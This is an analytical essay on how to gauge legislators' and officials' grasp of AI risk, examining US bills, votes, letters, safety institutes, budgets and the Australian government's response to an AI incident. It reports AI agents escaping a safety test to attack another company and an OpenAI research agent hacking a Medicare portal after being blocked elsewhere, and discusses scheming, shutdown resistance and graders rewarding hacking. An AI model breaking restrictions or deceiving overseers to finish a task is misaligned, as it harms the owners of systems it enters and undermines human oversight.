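One way to test whether private impressions are reliable would be to recruit a campaigner and a lobbyist who had both recently met the same 30 politicians. Each would independently write down which parts of the argument about AI risk each politician could explain, and which they got wrong. If the two accounts largely agreed, such impressions would be worth collecting on a larger scale. If the campaigner and the lobbyist each gave the best marks to politicians who shared their own views, the accounts would mainly show who agreed with whom.

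## Bills, votes and letters

Bills, votes and letters are public, while private meetings leave few records that an outsider can check. A bill can reveal more than a speech, because a legislator can warn an audience about "dangerous AI" without saying which systems she means. To write a bill, someone has to define those systems in words that a judge could apply to a company that doesn't want to comply.

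In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill to test the most powerful AI models. The press release, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2025), opens with national security, civil liberties and labour protections. The bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), also defines "scheming behavior", in which an AI system deceives its designers or operators, for example by hiding what it can do. Someone who worked on the bill had probably read about AI deception, though not necessarily either senator.

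### Who wrote the text

Senators rarely write legal language themselves. Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) has the heading "Senate Legislative Counsel Draft Copy". The Legislative Counsel's lawyers turn senators' ideas into bills, and they can make a vague idea look precise.

Advocacy groups and companies write model bills for legislators to copy. For *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (ACLU, 2026), the American Civil Liberties Union used software to compare bills with two such models and found that the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, a Senate bill, closely resembled the one from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. The Senate bill's wording is therefore mainly evidence of what the Lawyers' Committee knew, though the sponsor may have understood every clause.

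A chatbot may also have helped write a bill. Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* quotes someone who did not know how many colleagues were "just blindly asking ChatGPT for things".

Changes to a bill can be better evidence of its sponsor's understanding than the first draft. During a committee's line-by-line review, a colleague may propose an amendment the sponsor has not seen. If she can explain on the spot why the amendment would let a dangerous model go untested, she probably understands the bill.

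### Six questions to ask of a bill

- **Which systems does it cover?** Developers need to be able to tell whether the law applies to them, preferably before they build anything.
- **Which harm does it name?** "Unsafe AI" could mean a biased hiring tool or a model that helps somebody make a weapon.
- **How would the harm arise?** The duties in the bill should interrupt some step between the AI system and the harm.
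- **What triggers a duty?** A rule that applies only when a company releases a model does nothing about accidents during training.
- **Who verifies?** Developers could check their own work, or an auditor or government agency could do it.
- **What follows a failure?** Refusing to take a test and doing badly on it are different failures, and a bill may punish only one of them.

An omission from a bill is not always a mistake. According to the IPU's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy*, an Argentine bill from July 2024 would set up a Federal Observatory on Artificial Intelligence. A legislator who wants the government to monitor AI before regulating it has no reason to include penalties for developers in such a bill.

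The questions apply to bills with very different aims. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would collect evidence. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would stop developers from building AI that exceeds human abilities. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would regulate the largest developers and override some state laws.

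The answers for the ban come from the sponsors' one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), and their later press release, which the Orlando Advocate republished as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The answers for the FRONTIER Act come from the sponsors' outline, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a summary by the bill-tracking service BillTrack50, and Broadband Breakfast's report *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

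| | Hawley-Blumenthal | Sanders-Casar | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | AI that exceeds people in most domains or could disempower humanity, plus a pause on "advanced AI" | Models from developers that train above 10^26 operations |
| Harm | Loss of control, scheming, weapons, damage to infrastructure, lost liberties and jobs | Destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Catastrophic risk |
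| Mechanism | AI deceives its overseers, resists shutdown or modifies itself | AI resists shutdown, hacks computers or builds new AI | A planned revision covers AI that helps build new AI |
| Trigger | Developing a covered model | Developing a banned or paused system | Developer's size, or an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Verifier | Department of Energy | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Licensed private verifiers for the very largest developers |
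| After a failure | At least $1 million a day for not taking part | Up to 20 years in prison, and a "corporate death penalty" | Up to $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order |

### A test that nobody can fail

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill covers models by the number of operations used to train them. This rule is practical because developers can estimate the number in advance, but the number becomes a weaker guide to a model's abilities as training methods improve. Suppose developers halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. After seven years, when the programme would expire, they could match a model that needs 10^26 operations today with less than 1% of that computing, and the bill would not cover the new model.

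The drafters seem to have anticipated this. The bill requires the energy secretary to recommend rules that account for improvements in "algorithmic efficiency", and lets the secretary propose a new definition of the models it covers. But Congress would have to pass a resolution to approve the new definition, which could take years.

Its definition of loss of control is weaker. Any one of seven conditions is enough, including that a system "behaves contrary to its instruction". A chatbot that replies in French when asked to answer in English would count. The programme is supposed to measure how likely such incidents are, and under this definition the likelihood would be close to 100% for every model. A stricter definition could keep only the conditions about subverting oversight and shutdown, and about changing safety constraints without permission.

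The bill also doesn't require a model to pass any test before release. To release a covered model, a developer must take part in the programme and hand over whatever information the energy secretary requests. It could then release the model even if the model had schemed in every test. This may be deliberate, since the bill's stated purpose is to give Congress evidence before it chooses permanent rules. A legislator who understood the bill would not tell voters that it keeps dangerous models off the market.

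Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill provides no new money and predicts that mandatory reporting backed by fines would turn into active regulation. That is a fair objection from someone who wants fewer rules. An advocate of more rules could object that the release ban applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody. Such a ban would not have prevented the July 2026 incident described in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), when more than 1,000 agents broke out of a safety test that OpenAI was running and attacked another company, Hugging Face.

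### A ban whose definition changed

When Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026, their summary defined superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" people's cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". That is closer to AGI than to superintelligence, and a court might have decided it covered chatbots already on sale. In the 23 September release, the AI has to *exceed* people across *most* domains. Somebody had noticed the problem, but it could have been a senator, an aide, a government lawyer or a critic who read the first version.

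The first version also looks borrowed. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, published a year earlier, defines superintelligence as AI that "exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit" three characteristics. The September summary uses nearly the same phrase and includes one of the three, the ability to "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". But the bill also requires that the AI can work autonomously for long periods and modify itself in ways that could escape human control. Without those two requirements, the later definition was much broader. It also had greater consequences, because the earlier bill used its definition only to decide what to study.

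The second part of the new definition covers any AI with "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity". Nobody can test for that directly, so the proposed department would look for more specific abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. A developer might discover these abilities only after training the model. The temporary pause on advanced AI would partly solve this by stopping the training runs most likely to produce such a model until the department had rules for reviewing them.

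The department would then "supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities". Developers may not be able to remove one ability from a trained model and leave the rest intact, as a mechanic can with a faulty car part. An interviewer could ask either sponsor what the department should do if removal failed. Destroying the model would be a coherent answer, but the summary mentions destruction only for superintelligence.

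The sponsors show a better understanding of how the harm would arise. On a press call, Casar said the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. In the release, he also distinguishes misuse (AI "wielded by the wrong humans") from loss of control (rogue AI).

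The incidents Sanders and Casar cite are better evidence for the pause than for the ban. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) uses the Hugging Face attack as its main example. The agents coordinated and broke the company's restrictions, but they probably did not outperform people in most domains, so the ban might not have applied to them.

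The sponsors of the national ban also commit the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls. This shows they understand that an American law alone would not stop another country from building superintelligence, even if a sceptic may doubt that China would agree.

### A bill to override state laws

Pre-empting state law means replacing it with federal law or forbidding it. The FRONTIER Act would pre-empt state law by stopping states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) adds that states could keep their general laws, protections for minors, and rules for people and companies that use AI.

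The sponsors' outline states the principle that the federal government should displace states only in areas where the bill itself sets rules. A legislator who accepts this can explain why a state could still punish AI-assisted fraud but could not write its own audit rules for frontier developers.

The bill would also let the commerce secretary restrict or suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. Campaigners and companies might disagree about whether these limits are dangerous or fair, but both could agree that the drafters had considered what happens when the government makes a mistake.

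Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, offers some of the best reasoning against federal pre-emption. In a debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he said states should handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He also criticised a three-year bar on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

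Fiefia's proposal would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents. The FRONTIER Act would bar new state rules in both areas, among others, so he has a stake in the argument. He says that states stepped in because Congress had not acted, so an interviewer could ask whether he would drop his proposal if Congress imposed the same duties.

Matt Schruers, who runs a trade group for technology companies, complained that some state laws require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do it. This is a better argument than saying regulation stifles innovation, because he identifies two duties that a company might be unable to meet at the same time.

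In November 2026, Trahan published a new outline that would make the federal rules a minimum and leave stricter state laws in force. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that the new version would also add disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement. These additions would fill in the mechanism row of the table. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. He may object that companies would no longer have a single set of rules, so his position is not evidence that he understands AI less well than Trahan does.

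### Reading hundreds of documents at once

Reading three bills this closely takes hours, and legislators have introduced hundreds. In *When AI Meets AI*, Heonuk Ha of the University of Michigan used AI methods to group more than 200 US bills about AI by theme. According to the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy*, the themes ranged from innovation and security to data governance in healthcare, and Ha found Democrats more active and more positive in promoting AI.

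That seems to contradict Mathur's survey for NOTUS, which found Republicans mostly positive about AI and Democrats mostly critical. But she also used members' statements, and usually counted support for safeguards as criticism. Bills that fund AI research usually sound positive, and bills that fund AI safety research might too. A few Democrats who wrote many such bills could also have shifted the result for their party. Neither finding shows which party understands AI better.

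An earlier review, George Washington University's *Federal legislative proposals pertaining to generative AI* (2023), examined the kinds of risk addressed in a narrower set of bills. It found that bills in the 2023–24 Congress acknowledged both near-term harms, such as discrimination, and existential ones, such as AI that escapes a data centre, and it described their approach as "scattered".

*Regulating AI*, the study of state committees mentioned earlier, examines reports instead of bills because reports record more of the deliberation. The researchers ran up to 64 search queries for each state and checked the top ten results. They found AI committees in 31 states, 18 of which had published a report. They then scored how deeply each report discussed AI's benefits and risks in each sector and compared the risks with those in the AI Risk Repository, a classification drawn from the research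 literature.

The reports emphasised benefits more than risks, and their discussions of risk tended to be brief and vague. They treated risks one at a time and often left out how harm depends on the people and institutions around an AI system. For example, a report might cover errors in a welfare agency's software but not whether overworked staff would notice them.

None of the 18 reports covers multi-agent risk. That looks like a serious gap now, but the committees wrote before anyone knew about the Hugging Face attack, in which agents coordinated through a shared message board. A committee may also leave out a risk because its governor asked for ideas on using AI in public services, or because it thinks the risk is a federal matter. The missing risks are therefore most useful as topics to raise with committee members.

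*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general tool, which scores how strongly a proposal emphasises each of five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. The researchers interviewed experts to help design the scoring rubrics, then checked each rubric against policy documents, ranging from 10 for antitrust to 28 for industrial policy. Because commercial language models' answers vary with the prompt, they also compared those models' scores with those of a model calibrated to the rubrics.

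One of their measures is cosine similarity, which compares two texts as lists of numbers. In the simplest version, the numbers are word counts. "Developers shall test models before deployment" has six words, and adding "not" after "shall" makes a seven-word sentence that contains all six. The similarity is 6/√(6 × 7), or about 0.93 out of 1, although one sentence requires tests and the other forbids them. More sophisticated versions reduce this problem, but a person should still read the clause.

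A legislator with 300 bills to sort could use Carvão and colleagues' tool to see that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill is mostly about safety. They do not claim to measure whether a policy would work, and she would probably not learn from the tool that a model could do badly on the bill's tests and still go on sale.

### Ninety-nine votes to one

On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a large budget bill. The vote alone does not show that those 99 senators recognised the dangers of AI.

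Suppose for illustration that 20 of the 100 senators understood AI risk. If the one dissenter was not among them, all 20 voted with the majority, as did 79 of the other 80. The likelihood ratio is about 1.01, so a vote with the majority raises the chance that a senator understands from 20% to 20.2%. If the dissenter was one of the 20, the chance falls to 19.2%. An observer can learn almost nothing about an individual senator from any vote this lopsided, whatever its subject.

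The vote does show that the Senate would not accept that moratorium in that form on that day. Senators could have opposed it to preserve their states' powers or laws that protect children online. *Regulating AI* reports that the plan also threatened states' federal funding, which would worry even a senator who had never thought about AI. Once it was clear that the amendment would pass, some supporters of the moratorium may have joined the majority to avoid a useless and unpopular vote. Senators who took a public position while the result was still in doubt gave better evidence of conviction.

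The vote was at least about one subject, which is unusual because legislators often bundle unrelated measures into a single vote. *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* (Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam, 2025) analysed 147 AI-related laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. The laws came from an archive whose annotators sort them by a fixed list of concepts (*Introducing AGORA*). Most of the 147 were from National Defense Authorization Acts, the annual laws that set defence policy. A senator may have voted for one of these acts because of soldiers' pay or a shipyard in their state, without ever reading the clause about AI.

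A bill that covers several issues can include a test for loss of control alongside rules to protect children. The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a package from the office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has safety rules for chatbots that children use and an "Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program" in the Department of Energy. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill puts a programme with the same name in the same department, so one office probably copied it from the other. Blackburn's act would also make companies report layoffs caused by AI, according to the *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* (Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn). Colleagues could support the act for any of these provisions.

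Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, combined several bipartisan bills on subjects such as fraud, education and the energy efficiency of data centres, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes the FRONTIER Act as one part of that draft. A vote on the FRONTIER Act alone would be better evidence of a member's view of frontier AI than a vote on the whole draft.

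Party discipline causes a similar problem. In many parliaments, leaders tell members how to vote and nearly all obey. If Ruth Dekker's party orders its 340 members to support an AI licensing bill and all of them do, her vote shows only what the leaders decided. A free vote, on which leaders give no instruction, would be more informative. American parties usually have less control over how members vote, but the majority's leaders largely decide which bills get a vote. A member of Congress may have no record on loss of control because she has never had the chance to vote on it.

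### Bills that will not pass

In September 2026, the Sanders-Casar bill faced "long odds" in a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Most AI bills faced similar odds. The Next Web's *Cure cancer, cage the chatbots* describes a group of bills that members introduced in about ten days around 4 July, almost none of which was likely to become law.

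Legislators can use a bill with no chance of passing to take a public position. Axios suggests that even if Sanders's bill fails, it shows he believes there is an audience for much more aggressive policy. A badly drafted clause would do him little harm, because no company will have to obey it. Careful drafting in such a bill is therefore slightly better evidence that somebody in the office cares about the details than it would be in a bill that could pass.

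A symbolic bill can also become a serious one. The sponsors wanted the ban to be a top priority if Democrats won Congress, and in November they won both chambers. Bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs. If the new version explained what happens when a dangerous ability cannot be removed, that would suggest they or their staff had learned something since September.

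### Co-sponsors and letters

A legislator can co-sponsor a bill in a minute, without explaining why. BillTrack50 lists six sponsors for the FRONTIER Act, three from each party. One is Suhas Subramanyam, who asked the good follow-up question about jobs at the September 2025 hearing. Another is Scott Peters, a California Democrat. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte), he says he backed the first draft so that the sponsors could develop a better bill, and that the process worked. A reporter could ask him which change improved the bill most. If he could describe the change and the problem it solved, his sponsorship would be much better evidence of understanding.

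Signing a group letter is just as easy. In May 2026, 35 members of Congress wrote to the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. One aide could have drafted the letter and the other 34 offices could have agreed to it by email. A member worried about hacking also has a good reason to write to this official, even if she has no opinion on whether AI could escape human control.

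The reasons given in a letter are more useful than the number of signatures. According to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders in September 2026 to speed up AI oversight bills. They cited a specific kind of failure, incidents in which autonomous agents had escaped controlled environments. A researcher could ask each member which pending bill would have prevented one of those incidents, and at which step. Members who had signed as a favour to a colleague would find this hard to answer.

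Researchers could also look at what signers do after a letter gets a reply. Most will probably do nothing, whether or not they understand the subject. But if the official answers that companies already test their models, and one member writes back to ask who checks the results, she has asked the fifth question on the checklist without relying on a letter drafted for the whole group.

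## Ministers and officials: staffing, budgets and responses to incidents

A minister speaks for a whole government, and officials mostly speak through ministers, so neither leaves the kind of personal record that a legislator does. Officials who think their minister has misunderstood AI risk will normally say so in private or keep quiet. Outsiders can still see whom a government hires, what it spends, which powers it grants, what its strategy papers contain and how it responds to warnings, though most of this is evidence about the institution rather than its leader.

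Strategy papers are useful mainly for details that politics did not require. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* is an editor's summary of the US government's strategy. According to the summary, the plan would remove regulations and build infrastructure, but it also prioritises evaluations, biosecurity and interpretability (research into how models produce their answers). Someone who only wanted to please technology companies would have had little reason to include interpretability, so one of the drafters probably knew the field.

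### Two testing institutes

Britain and the United States each founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, ministers admitted that governments could develop effective policies on AI only "if they understand the technology better than they do today".

The British institute, now the AI Security Institute, lists more than 100 technical staff. Its leaders include people who have worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the intelligence agency GCHQ. One of them, Jade Leung, was already the prime minister's AI adviser when she was given a second post at the centre of government. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) describes that post as security adviser to its AI Taskforce. This staffing is good evidence that a prime minister could get an informed answer quickly, but it doesn't show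 that he asked for one.

The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department, and has had much less stable leadership. In April 2026, the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and NIST's director became acting head. An Associated Press report from November 2026, republished by La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, says that the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Congress had started asking for an explanation in August. Without published research, outsiders can no longer judge the work of the remaining evaluators, though it may be excellent.

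Both institutes test models before release, and both have relied on companies' consent to do so. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the British institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. An evaluator who needs a company's permission to test its next model has a reason to be careful about criticising the last one, so a mild public report is weak evidence of what the evaluator thinks.

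### What a new name shows

In February 2025, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name. According to ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications. In a statement to the UK Parliament, Kyle described the institute's priorities as ones it had "always focussed on". The institute's next move supports him. It launched the Alignment Project, which offers researchers grants of up to £1 million, and up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, for work on what the UK government calls "safe, controllable AI". Those grants are much better evidence of what the institute understands than either name, since the name change alone could have suggested that the government was no longer interested in loss of control.

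The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* also lists the centre's new tasks, which included making voluntary testing agreements with developers, assessing cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and looking for "covert malicious behavior" in AI systems, chiefly foreign ones. His department therefore still planned to study more risks than his complaint alone suggested.

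In autumn 2026, the centre got a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Donald Trump ordered the executive branch on 29 September to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The order, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, gives the new term federal law's existing definition of artificial intelligence, which includes chatbots and far simpler systems.

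Renaming an AI office can mean little, as the Pentagon's main AI office shows. On 13 November, it became the Super Intelligence Office and got a new logo and website. *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that existing programmes continued and that, under Marine Corps guidance on the new term, rules on security and responsible use stayed the same. The office may now be publishing less, since experts quoted in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) wanted it to publish the kind of information it had published under its old name.

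The order also makes the word "superintelligence" a less reliable signal of what American officials understand. Before September 2026, an official who used it probably meant AI far more capable than people. Now it may refer to software that sorts invoices, and officials have to use it whether or not they know its older meaning. Researchers who count the term in government documents will need to treat those from before and after the order separately. The new legal definition that Trump told officials to propose may be a better signal. They have 60 days to propose it, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. If it distinguishes today's systems from ones that would surpass people, that would suggest that someone involved has thought about the difference.

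### What a budget shows

The US centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to La Nación. Like other costly signals, budgets are better evidence of priorities than of understanding. A finance minister may spend nothing on the risk of losing control of AI because he thinks it far-fetched or because he has never heard of it.

How a government divides its money is more informative than the total. In October 2026, the British government announced an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) also lists £165 million for a biosecurity initiative and £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs. The people who drew up these plans distinguished testing models from stopping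 biological threats and from helping workers. The sums don't show which risk the government thinks is worst, because a laboratory costs more than a team of economists.

The ministers mentioned fewer risks than their spending covered. The chancellor, John Healey, spoke about working people's concerns. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, mentioned cyberattacks and biological risks, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, mentioned people who want to use AI to do harm. None of these remarks is about loss of control, although the institute they were funding pays for research on it. They may have understood that risk and preferred to talk about threats that voters recognise.

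Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill from Jay Obernolte that would put the American centre into law and authorise its funding. If the bill became law, a president could not abolish the centre alone. But authorising money only permits Congress to provide it later, so a member could vote for the bill and then vote against the funding.

### A warning in a public inbox

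A government can prepare a budget for months, but it has to respond to a warning with whatever knowledge and procedures it already has. In September 2026, Australia learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website. On 23 November, Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct what happened, in Australian time:

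- 19 June: An agent that OpenAI has asked to research medical spending tries and fails to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacks a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieves public and non-public data.
- 12 August: By now, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public.
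- 11 September: The agency's staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September: They confirm the weakness and rate the incident's impact "low". They tell the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, and take the portal offline.
- 17 September: The agency briefs Gallagher's advisers, and she asks for an urgent meeting.
- 19 September: The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out.
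- 24 September: The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public.

The "low" rating was reasonable as a measure of damage, since OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. But the rating did not reflect how the incident happened, and an agent breaking into a government computer to finish a research task was new to Australia. On 18 September, officials repeated the rating in a written submission for the minister and said the breach had no regulatory implications. They may have meant only that the breach broke none of the agency's own rules. Within weeks, the government was considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents.

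Services Australia told the intelligence agency on the day it confirmed the weakness, but the AI Safety Institute heard four days later, after one of Gallagher's staff texted to ask whether anyone had contacted it. The agency's security chief replied that the first effort had gone into checking and fixing the problem as "a cyber incident". The staffer suggested sending the institute some advice "as we will get asked when they were advised". Australia had an institution that might have understood the agent's behaviour, but the people handling the breach did not think to call it, and the staffer who did was at least partly worried about how the delay would look.

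Ministers described the agent's behaviour fairly well when they went public. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Albanese saying that the agent "found a way around those blocks". The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, compared this to scaling a fence. Both remarks distinguish the hack from ordinary browsing, but neither explains why an agent would break in without being told to.

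Marles also said that the agent's contact with three other websites, including the Institute of Health and Welfare's, appeared "entirely normal" because it had reached only public information. This looks too reassuring, because the timeline in the released papers begins with the agent's failed attempt to get non-public data from the same institute. He may not have known about the attempt when he spoke. Because a failed attempt does no damage, a minister who asks only what was lost will miss it, even though it shows an agent's propensity to get around restrictions about as well as a successful one does.

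Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay but also said that investigators would examine why government systems had failed to notice the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The second statement is better evidence of understanding, because any leader would be angry about the delay, but fewer would draw attention to their own government's failure.

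On 6 October, a parliamentary committee of 12 MPs and senators questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Asked why the company had not gone straight to ministers, he said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He also agreed with a suggestion that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. The suggestion was useful because it identified a weakness that an apology from OpenAI would not fix.

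Kwon said that OpenAI would welcome compulsory reporting. If the law had required companies to report a breach within three days of finding it, the government would have heard by about 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still eight weeks after the hack. Such a law would not have stopped the agent, helped OpenAI notice sooner or made anyone read the inbox. A legislator who supports such a law and can explain this would do well on the fourth part of the definition of understanding.

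The committee could also have asked how OpenAI grades its agents' work. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted by La Nación, points out that evaluators who check only an agent's final answer can miss a huge mistake along the way. An agent that hacked a portal and returned the correct figure for medical spending would pass such a check, and training could then reward the hacking.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the Australian government wants investment from American AI companies while it considers further regulation. Information Age expects dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. The text of that legislation will be better evidence of what ministers learned than their statements in September.

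### Trump's words and his government's documents

Leaders' remarks and official documents diverged more sharply in the United States. Axios reported that in mid-September 2026 Trump dismissed calls for guardrails and said the only one AI needed was a strong, smart president. On 29 September, he said that people would use advanced models for good and that the authorities could identify anyone who misused them, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). This addresses only misuse, and in the Australian case there was no misuser to identify, because OpenAI had given its agent an innocent task.

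That same day, Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is more sophisticated than his remarks. It asks companies to monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training as well as after release, which matters because the Medicare agent was internal and OpenAI had never released it. It also asks them to commission outside assessments and create independent board committees to receive the results. Whoever wrote the accord knew where recent incidents had started, but that person could have been a White House official or a company lawyer.

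The accord is voluntary, and the White House calls it "morally binding". La Nación reports that the administration has not said how it will check whether companies comply. Trump's signature doesn't show whether he understood the need for enforcement. He may have understood it and rejected it, since he argues that strict regulation would help China.

On 4 October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports. Clayton is a lawyer and former financial regulator who helped set up his law firm's cybersecurity practice. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that he is not an AI researcher. The other leaders named so far run the consumer protection agency, the Pentagon's technology research and the government's personnel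 office. Coordinating agencies and testing models take different skills, so appointing a generalist isn't evidence of ignorance, though it does make the choice of staff under him more important.

Clayton told a reporter that "the risk of not being first is high", referring to China. But the force's charter also requires it to review how companies report breaches and hacks, and to recommend ways to strengthen the government's response, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The force's report is due within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. Readers could check whether it distinguishes AI agents that break in on their own from criminals who use them, and whether it identifies who would verify the companies' promises.

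A Justice Department task force, announced on 5 November, takes a narrower view of the danger. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its founding memorandum, which concentrates on misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. Prosecutors bring cases against people and organisations, so this emphasis probably reflects the department's job more than any gap in its lawyers' knowledge.

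The best-informed officials may be moving closer to the president. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Two former officials said that by November CAISSI staff had been told to report there informally. Supporters say this could bring the centre more prominence and money, while critics fear politicians will alter or suppress its findings. If the centre's budget grows and it resumes publishing test results, including ones that embarrass American companies, the supporters were probably right.

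### Statements for foreign readers

Chinese officials' private views are even harder to observe from outside. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) searched for public statements from both countries that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection shows that such statements exist but not how common they are. Many of the Chinese statements come from academics who may or may not have influence in Beijing.

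The most informative Chinese example is a set of security requirements from the committee that writes the country's cybersecurity standards. In them, the committee tells companies to be cautious about models that can "deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify". It names specific abilities, and it had no diplomatic reason to impress the Chinese companies it was addressing. The committee also tells them to prevent content that violates "core Socialist values". The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a translated promise to make AI "safe" could refer to either kind of rule.

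China's Global AI Governance Initiative is harder to interpret. In it, the government calls for testing based on levels of risk, a United Nations institution to govern AI, and access to the technology for every country. A government that understood AI risk might propose all this, but so might one that wanted to win over poorer countries or weaken American control of the technology. One could separate these motives by looking at whether the government acts on risk when doing so hurts its other interests. For example, if Chinese regulators delayed a leading domestic model because it had deceived its testers, that would be strong evidence that they took deception seriously.

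Joint declarations are weaker evidence still. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, which mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Diplomats negotiate such wording until every signatory accepts it, so the 29 signatures are not independent evidence that each signatory understands the risk.

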